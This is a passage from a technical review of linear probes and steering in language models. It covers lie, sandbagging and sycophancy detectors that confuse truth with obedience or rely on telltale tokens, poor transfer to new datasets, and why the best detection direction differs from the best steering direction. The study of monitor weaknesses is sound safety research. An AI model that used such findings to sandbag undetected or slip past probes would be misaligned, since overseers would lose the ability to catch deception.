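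The informative cases are wrong answers the model endorses and correct answers it rejects. Lu derives which of them a mean-difference probe should favour. Suppose that correctness shifts the activations by $\alpha$ in one direction or its opposite, and the model's own judgement shifts them by $\beta$ along another. Take the mean difference between answers that are correct and endorsed and answers that are wrong and rejected. On this direction, wrong but endorsed answers outscore correct but rejected ones by an average of

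$$4(\beta^2-\alpha^2)$$

The larger effect wins. In Anna's case, $\beta=3$ and $\alpha=0.3$, which gives 35.64, the gap between the scores of $b$ and $c$.

Lu also computed the mean difference between all correct and all incorrect answers, without using the model's judgements. This direction, taken from one subject and tested on the other, ranked wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The training data included some cases where correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, so the problem can arise even when the two labels sometimes differ. Lu selected questions that produced both right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use.

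Obedience also often coincides with truth, because people usually ask models for correct answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. A probe then compares "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

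They also had models play 15 characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther. If each false answer follows the character's system prompt and each true answer follows the default prompt, a probe can tell them apart by the prompt alone. They therefore ran a second version that places both answers after the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
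|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five are linear probes, and they differ mainly in their training data. The last is von Klinski and colleagues' own, and its training data includes extra questions that make truth and obedience conflict, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. But there may be other confusions that nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and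 two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### When the text gives the answer away

The competing property can be as simple as the presence of certain words. If a system prompt orders a model to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), or the model writes in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer, a probe can detect those words without detecting anything about the model's performance.

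*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on tokens that give the behaviour away, such as those in system prompts and written reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard when researchers test monitors that read only a model's output.

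Filtering might remove more than superficial cues, since the activations at those tokens could also carry the model's plan. The study's second test avoids this problem by using models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. But a model trained this way may underperform automatically, without any internal sign that it is holding back, so the low sandbagging score doesn't prove that the original probes detected only words.

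Probes for harmful requests show a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested them on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and found that they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its own probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of similar prompts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its cues should fall to about 0.5, so the remaining text must have led these probes to usually score harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones.

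A probe can also pick up on a text's layout. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models recognise when someone is testing them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and don't generalise to free-form prompts.

Still, some probes detect more than words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right on every aspect of 60.5% of these requests, compared with 38.6% for a classifier that only counted words. On ordinary requests, the figures were 94.0% and 83.3%. The probes' lead over the classifier was larger on the misleading requests, but their accuracy was about a third lower, so they probably relied on the wording as well.

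### Scores within and across datasets

Deception probes often perform far better on the kind of data they were trained on than on other kinds. Three studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging and on two insider trading datasets.

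Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a popular probe design on ten datasets. Its training examples are statements of fact that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and the label records which instruction was given. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't use them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. One of their tests covers sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

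| Test data | Study | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | Yoo and Skapars | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | Yoo and Skapars | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | Yoo and Skapars | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Ten deception datasets | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.374 to 0.984 | at least 0.993 on nine |
| Sycophantic lying | Ying and colleagues | about 0.55 | above 0.95 |

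Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The worst score in the table, 0.374, comes from scenarios that put a model under pressure to lie. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and gives a truthful but damaging answer. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to truth-telling where the role calls for a lie. The best of their specialised probes raised the score on these scenarios to 0.697, although they chose it using its results on the test data.

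Good transfer doesn't prove that a probe has learned the intended property. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about others in all six combinations. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

### Why a probe fails on new data

A probe may fail on a new dataset because the concept is absent from the activations there. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) raise this possibility in *Did you lie?* for models trained to make false statements. A model that learns to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without treating it as false, and in either case there is no lie for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most of the trained models they surveyed held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

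One way to check whether the activations represent the concept is to train a new probe on labelled examples from the new dataset. If it does well on held-out examples, something in the activations predicts the labels, but that could be a cue specific to the new dataset. The near-perfect scores in the last column of the table therefore don't show that the activations represent the concept, unless the labels separate it from such cues. Poor performance isn't conclusive either, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

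If the concept is present, it may lie along a different direction from the one the probe learned. Yoo and Skapars broke the role-playing activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-playing would transfer well to sandbagging. With an average of 14 directions, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to about 0.83. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data, so that data was enough to learn a useful direction once the less useful ones were removed. However, the search used labelled sandbagging examples. When a language model chose the directions without those examples, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the AUROC reached only 0.662.

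Ying and colleagues also found that truth was still decodable where their probes failed, since a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one. That doesn't require the model to have one general feature for truth, because a probe can add up several narrower directions. They measured how closely two probes, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, agree on a test set:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

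Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$). The ordinary cosine between the weights did much worse (0.56) because it also counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result means that a probe transfers well when its scores resemble those of a probe trained on the new dataset. The measure is useful for diagnosis, but it requires labels from the new dataset.

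A third explanation is that the training labels didn't distinguish the concept from another property. To check this, one can score the original probe on cases where the concept and a likely alternative predict different labels. If the probe's output consistently matches the alternative, as it did for most of the probes in von Klinski and colleagues' obedience test, the training set needs cases where the two properties conflict. More data of the same kind won't help, because the labels will still fit both. If the output matches neither property, it is more likely that the concept's direction has changed or that the concept is absent from the representation.

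More than one explanation can apply. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the true bit was decodable along another direction, and the ally-trained probe missed it because nothing in its labels favored that direction.

### When a cue is good enough

Someone who wants to catch bad behaviour may not care which property a probe has learned. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, which it can be even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is to make confident claims about what a model believes, and such a detector is not enough for that.

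Sometimes the cue a probe relies on is nearly the same as the property it is meant to detect. Palit and colleagues found that a small set of early-layer features for words, including derogatory words, largely explained the confidence of their toxicity probe. This mostly suits a filter that flags insults, though the filter could miss a politely worded insult or flag someone who quotes an insult.

In other cases, the cue has to accompany the target in the texts the probe is used on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes are a useful addition to text classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, but that both still have difficulty when the inputs change. A probe that flags a third of harmless but alarming prompts may be acceptable if such prompts are rare and a more careful check follows. It would be a poor basis for refusing requests from security researchers, who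 routinely use alarming words.

A probe's alarm threshold also has to suit the new texts. Cooney and colleagues tested an honest-or-deceptive-instruction probe on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie, whose written reasoning showed they knew the truth. The median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked most lies above honest answers. But the median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary conversations, and it no longer separated lies from honest answers.

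A cue also stops working if people learn to avoid it. Someone who knows that a filter reacts to certain words can rephrase a harmful request. And if the cue is visible in the text, a program that reads the text could find it too, so the probe's main advantage may be that it takes less compute. The strongest reason to look inside a model is to detect behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, such as unannounced sandbagging, on which the probes in the leakage study scored 0.51.

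## Detecting a concept and changing behaviour are different tasks

In most direct comparisons, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best changes it. Yet to test whether a model uses a property that a probe has found, researchers often change the activations along the probe's direction, assuming that the two directions are the same. A short calculation shows why they can differ.

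### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to the activations at some layer while the model runs. If $h$ is an activation, $w$ a direction of length 1 and $a$ a number that sets the strength, the later layers receive

$$h + a\,w$$

instead of $h$. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

The result has a dot product of zero with $w$ for every text, so later layers can no longer use differences between texts along $w$.

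Suppose a probe detects whether a text is in Spanish. If ablating the probe's direction makes the model stop answering Spanish questions in Spanish, the model was relying on something along that direction. If steering along the direction makes the model answer English questions in Spanish, the later layers respond as expected if the direction represents Spanish. Steering alone doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because a strong push can produce activations that no text would. Ablation can also mislead, because the direction may carry other information, and losing that information may worsen the output. Both tests need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough change to the activations will change the output.

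### Amnesic probing

In an early study of this kind, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues worked with BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe on the last layer, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

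BERT originally got 94% of the words right. These are four of the six properties they tested:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

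Phrase boundaries were clearly decodable, since the probe beat the accuracy of about 59% that always guessing the most common label would have achieved, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removal, though six is a small sample.

The result for phrase boundaries has two qualifications. First, the input in this test included the word BERT was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Second, they changed only the last layer, so earlier layers may already have used the information.

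Removing a property from a representation can also remove nearly everything else. Removing the grammatical relations between words took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT depends on those relations in particular.

### Why the best detector differs from the mean difference

Most steering methods add a single direction to the activations, often the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary among texts of the same class.

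A detector $w$ gives each text the score $w\cdot h$. The average scores of the two classes differ by $w\cdot\Delta\mu$, and within a class the scores have a variance of $w^\top\Sigma_W w$. A good detector makes the gap large compared with the spread, so it maximises

$$\frac{(w\cdot\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}$$

The length of $w$ cancels out, so we can fix the gap at 1 and minimise the variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, $2\Sigma_W w$, must be a multiple of the gradient of the gap, $\Delta\mu$. Therefore

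$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The Fisher discriminant is the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression with enough data finds the same direction.

Take activations with two coordinates and a mean difference of (1, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are independent. Dividing gives the discriminant (0.25, 4). For normal distributions, the AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/(\sqrt2\cdot\text{spread}))$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and the spread is the standard deviation within a class:

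| Direction | Gap | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.75 |
| Discriminant (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The concept shifts both coordinates equally, but the discriminant gives the first almost no weight because that coordinate is noisy. The cosine between the discriminant and the direction of the shift is 0.75.

Noise is a reason to ignore a coordinate when detecting a concept, but not when using the concept to change behaviour. On average, both coordinates are 1 higher in texts with the concept than in texts without it. Moving a representation along the discriminant by the distance between these two averages raises the first, noisier coordinate by 0.09 and the second by 1.41. If the later layers rely mainly on the first coordinate, this will hardly affect the output.

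Which direction steers better therefore depends on the later layers. Suppose the output changes by $g_1$ for each unit of the first coordinate and by $g_2$ for each unit of the second, both positive. At equal length, the mean difference has the larger effect when $g_1$ is more than about 0.45 times $g_2$. If the later layers used only the second coordinate, the discriminant would have the larger effect. The better direction for detection can thus differ from the better one for steering, but which one steers better has to be tested by experiment.

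One can get from the detector back to the mean difference by multiplying by the covariance of all the activations, $\Sigma_h$. If the two classes are equally common, this is the within-class covariance plus a quarter of $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, which accounts for the distance between the classes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\ 4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.0625\\ 2.0625\end{pmatrix}$$

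The result is a multiple of (1, 1). This always works. If a fraction $\pi$ of the texts have the concept and $w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, then

$$\Sigma_h w = \Sigma_W w + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,(\Delta\mu\cdot w) = \big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\cdot w\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

Each entry of $\Sigma_h w$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the detector's score, so the product shows how the coordinates vary with the score. The weights $w$ specify how to combine the coordinates into that score, and it is a mistake to read them as showing how the coordinates vary with the concept.

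### The directions in between

Earlier comparisons usually tested one probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions that runs from one to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a detector that takes full account of the covariance, and a very large one gives the mean difference. The unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example, $\tau$ is 2.125, and the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ is proportional to (0.39, 1) and has an AUROC of 0.86. In a real model, $\lambda$ must be positive because the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse.

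The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in how much more likely the model is to give a true answer than the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words when the prompt is the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

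A direction could look better merely because it disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that caused the same small side effect. They measured this side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and steering was best closer to the mean difference. The last two columns give the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ divided by that of the mean difference:

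| Concept and model | Best for detection | Best for steering | Relative effect at $\tau$ | Same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
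| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The matched texts address a possible flaw in the main experiment, where the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same texts, steering still favoured directions closer to the mean difference in all six cases. The exact optimum was less stable. In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 1.30 figure for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds when the prompt no longer included an instruction about answering truthfully.

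Gemma's mean-difference direction is the clearest case of a direction that can steer a model despite being a weak detector. It detects truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.596, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but steering along it changed the answers more than the same method did in Llama.

Much of the pattern fits a simple model in which only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Directions near the probe end have cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along the mean difference. The model therefore predicts weak steering near the probe end, and its predicted curves correlate with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimates the effect of some intermediate directions, so other parts of the push must matter too.

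Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In each, they compared the directions that steered about as well as the best one with those that detected about as well as the best one. In 59 combinations, the steering group lay further towards the mean difference, though in four of these the groups overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at Llama's layer 4, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. They also tried rotating the activations towards a direction instead of adding it, and the separation held in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare.

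The paper acknowledges limits on how far its findings extend. The experiments covered three instruction-tuned models and used single directions computed by formula, so trained probes may behave somewhat differently. They measured changes in probabilities rather than in the models' answers, and a push with a small side effect on neutral sentences may still disturb the task itself. The truthfulness directions also come from the same dataset as the test questions.

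### Carrying a direction to another model

Detectors and steering directions also transfer differently between models. Two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one can't be added to the other's activations. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit a linear map from model A to model B, $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}h_A + b$, and another from B to A.

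A steering direction is a change in the activations. If A's activation moves by $\delta$, the mapped activation moves by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, so that is the direction to add in B. A probe is a rule for computing a score. To apply A's probe to an activation from B, one first maps the activation back to A:

$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b') = (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

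The probe therefore needs the transpose of the reverse map. When Sadeghi and Becker instead transferred probes into Gemma using the rule for steering directions, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance.

With the right rule, a probe transferred from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that kept 81% would have an AUROC of 0.87. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each), it kept a smaller share than the probe did.

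The comparison favours probes somewhat, because an AUROC near 1 hardly falls when the two classes move a little closer together. The probes kept 65% to 79% when measured by the distance between the classes relative to their spread, still more than the steering directions in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts, which may explain part of the lost steering effect. All 12 cases involve the same three models, and nine were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. These models are probably more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is modest.

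### Equal detectors, unequal steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, which sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

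| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder latents by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. None of these methods steered nearly as well as asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

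Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They matched latents to the tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, and discarded latents with a low estimated effect on the model's output. The remaining latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench. This fits AxBench's other results, since part of the improvement may come from selecting latents for steering.

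In a study of conflicting instructions, the best detector of which instruction a model would follow was nearly useless for steering the model. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a system prompt that demanded one thing, such as an answer in JSON, and a user message that demanded the opposite. The model usually obeyed the user. Its activations just before the answer predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that knew only the type and wording of the conflict.

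The researchers tested steering on four conflicts and counted only coherent answers. Had they counted every answer, one direction would have appeared to double compliance with the system prompt, even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent answers. The direction that best separated the two outcomes, a mean difference divided by the covariance, raised this only to 15.6%. The average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

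The better direction is the average of four probes, so this result doesn't show that probes can't steer. Alone, the four probes reached only 11% to 26% at a strength where their average reached 39.5%. Averaging may cancel what is specific to JSON or to verb tenses and keep what the conflicts have in common. However, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering in only one model, and even the average had no effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and side.

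The directions in this study were also much further apart than in the two-coordinate example. The mean difference and its covariance-adjusted version were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022, although both predicted the outcome.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe's direction may affect behaviour even if the parts that look most important do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when labelling statements as true or false. Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model relied on something along that direction.

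They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, it contributes about $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score. One ranking ordered the features by how well they aligned with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$. Another ordered them by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features. The researchers removed different sets of 16:

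| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, with activity included | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The aligned features moved the probe's score more than the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment does not measure whether a feature is ever active. When the selection also accounted for activity, 16 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The probe was therefore useful for identifying what the model relied on, though its weights were a poor guide without information about activity.

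It is less clear that these features represent truth. In one test with the features high in both rankings, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to removing a truth signal, which takes away evidence for "True". But removing a general tendency to answer "True" would produce the same pattern. The study also covers mainly one model, one layer and one task.

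### When one direction does both jobs

The discriminant and the mean difference sometimes point in similar directions. If the two coordinates in the earlier example had the same variance, dividing by it would only rescale the mean difference, and both directions would be (1, 1). A single direction may also be good enough for both detecting a concept and changing behaviour without being the best at either.

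The language of a text is a good example. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the main directions in which the activations of a small Qwen model vary, and picked the one that best separated English from Chinese. With this direction added at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in the model's answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same size. The method also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and in a small Llama model. In one case, steering changed Llama's response to a harmful request from Spanish to English, but Llama still refused the request.

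Even here, the effect depended on the layer. Ablating the direction at Qwen's last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, but ablating it in early or middle layers changed nothing. Steering at the last layer also produced Chinese, but often as endless repetition.

AxBench also includes ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained to find one direction that both detects a concept and makes the model write about it. Its detection score was statistically tied with the best, and it steered far better than the other directions in the table. The usual gap between detecting and steering therefore partly reflects what people train their directions to do. Nanda and colleagues also used probes to find directions for the Othello board, and adding those directions changed the model's moves as expected.

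Sadeghi and Becker's results also include exceptions. In their main experiment, the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, although the matched texts suggest that this was largely due to the difference between the texts. When they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, the probe's direction worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma.

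This last experiment also used the two directions for different tasks, with a probe to select which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. Steering every question turned many uncertain mistakes into "I don't know", but also lost some correct answers. In Qwen, steering only the questions that the probe flagged kept 84% of the benefit and lost 29% as many correct answers. The corresponding figures were 65% and 33% in Llama, and 95% and 80% in Gemma. A simpler rule, based on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, did better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen, so the probe isn't clearly necessary.

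### What a failed steering attempt shows

A model may use a property even if steering along a probe's direction does nothing, because the push may have been too weak, in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer. In Llama, truthfulness was about equally decodable at layers 10 and 28, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.937. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering along the mean difference changed the preference for true answers by 0.455 nats at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. Testing only layer 28 would have made the property appear to have no effect.

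A single direction may also be only part of what the model uses. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about cause and effect in imaginary worlds where, for example, smoking prevents cancer. A probe recovered the answer that followed from the prompt about 97% of the time, while the models' own answers were right about half the time. In Qwen2.5 7B, changing the activation along one answer direction left accuracy almost unchanged. However, ablating that direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for paired questions with cause and effect swapped, while ablating a random direction removed none.

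The ablation is evidence that the model used something along the direction, even though steering failed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from 30 pairs and the direction may have carried information besides the answer. A method designed to erase all linear information about the answer removed only 22% of the difference. Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole activation at a late layer with one from a matching question about the ordinary world, which corrected 57% of the wrong answers. This shows that the activation at that layer can change the answer, but a whole activation contains far more than one property.

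Some properties can be decoded from a model's activations without giving us a useful way to change its behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, and seven attempts to use it to produce more correct answers. These included using the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained modifications. None gave a consistent improvement, and in a small test, one that had raised the reward during training did no better than a random direction. A plausible reason is that such a probe partly detects how easy a question is, and making the activations resemble those for an easy question doesn't supply the answer.

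How informative a null steering result is depends partly on whether the same steering can change anything related to the property. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a pattern in human gambling, where people take different risks after a settled loss than after one that is still open. In Gemma 3 4B, the mean-difference direction separated settled from open outcomes on new prompts, but steering along it left the median wager unchanged at every strength.

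They also steered the model along the direction while asking it whether the outcome was settled. Strong steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12.0%. Even without steering, the model's accuracy on this question was close to chance. If steering barely changes answers about the property itself, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that the wagers don't depend on the property. The evidence would be much stronger if steering at the same layer and strength clearly changed the direct answers but not the wagers.

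## When findings about embeddings hold for a model's internal activations

The person who uses an embedding chooses how to extract information from it. They can compare cosines, train a classifier, or try several methods and keep the best. With an activation, the model's later layers already do this using their own weights, and information they don't extract has no effect on the output. A researcher who trains a probe on an activation is treating it as an embedding, so the probe's score reflects a method the researcher chose, which may have little in common with the model's own.

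Even so, some of what researchers expect of activations started out as findings about embeddings. Such a finding carries over if four conditions hold:

1. It survives the changes of basis and scale between the two spaces.
2. The readout in the evaluation resembles what the model's later layers compute.
3. The inputs in the evaluation resemble the inputs the model receives.
4. An intervention on the activations confirms the effect.

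Some claims don't need all four conditions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate claims that a property is linearly decodable from claims that the model uses it. A claim about decodability needs only the conditions on basis and inputs, because decodability doesn't depend on later layers. A claim about use needs all four. An intervention alone is not enough, because it tests one model at one layer on one set of prompts. The other conditions give reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

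### Changes of basis and scale

A change of basis multiplies every vector $h$ by the same invertible matrix $A$. It can rotate the vectors, stretch them and mix their coordinates, but it loses no information. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives exactly the same scores afterwards if its weights change to match:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w\cdot h$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Any two classes that a linear probe could separate before the change therefore remain separable after it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, if several models assign the same probabilities to all texts, linear properties of this kind hold in all of them or in none.

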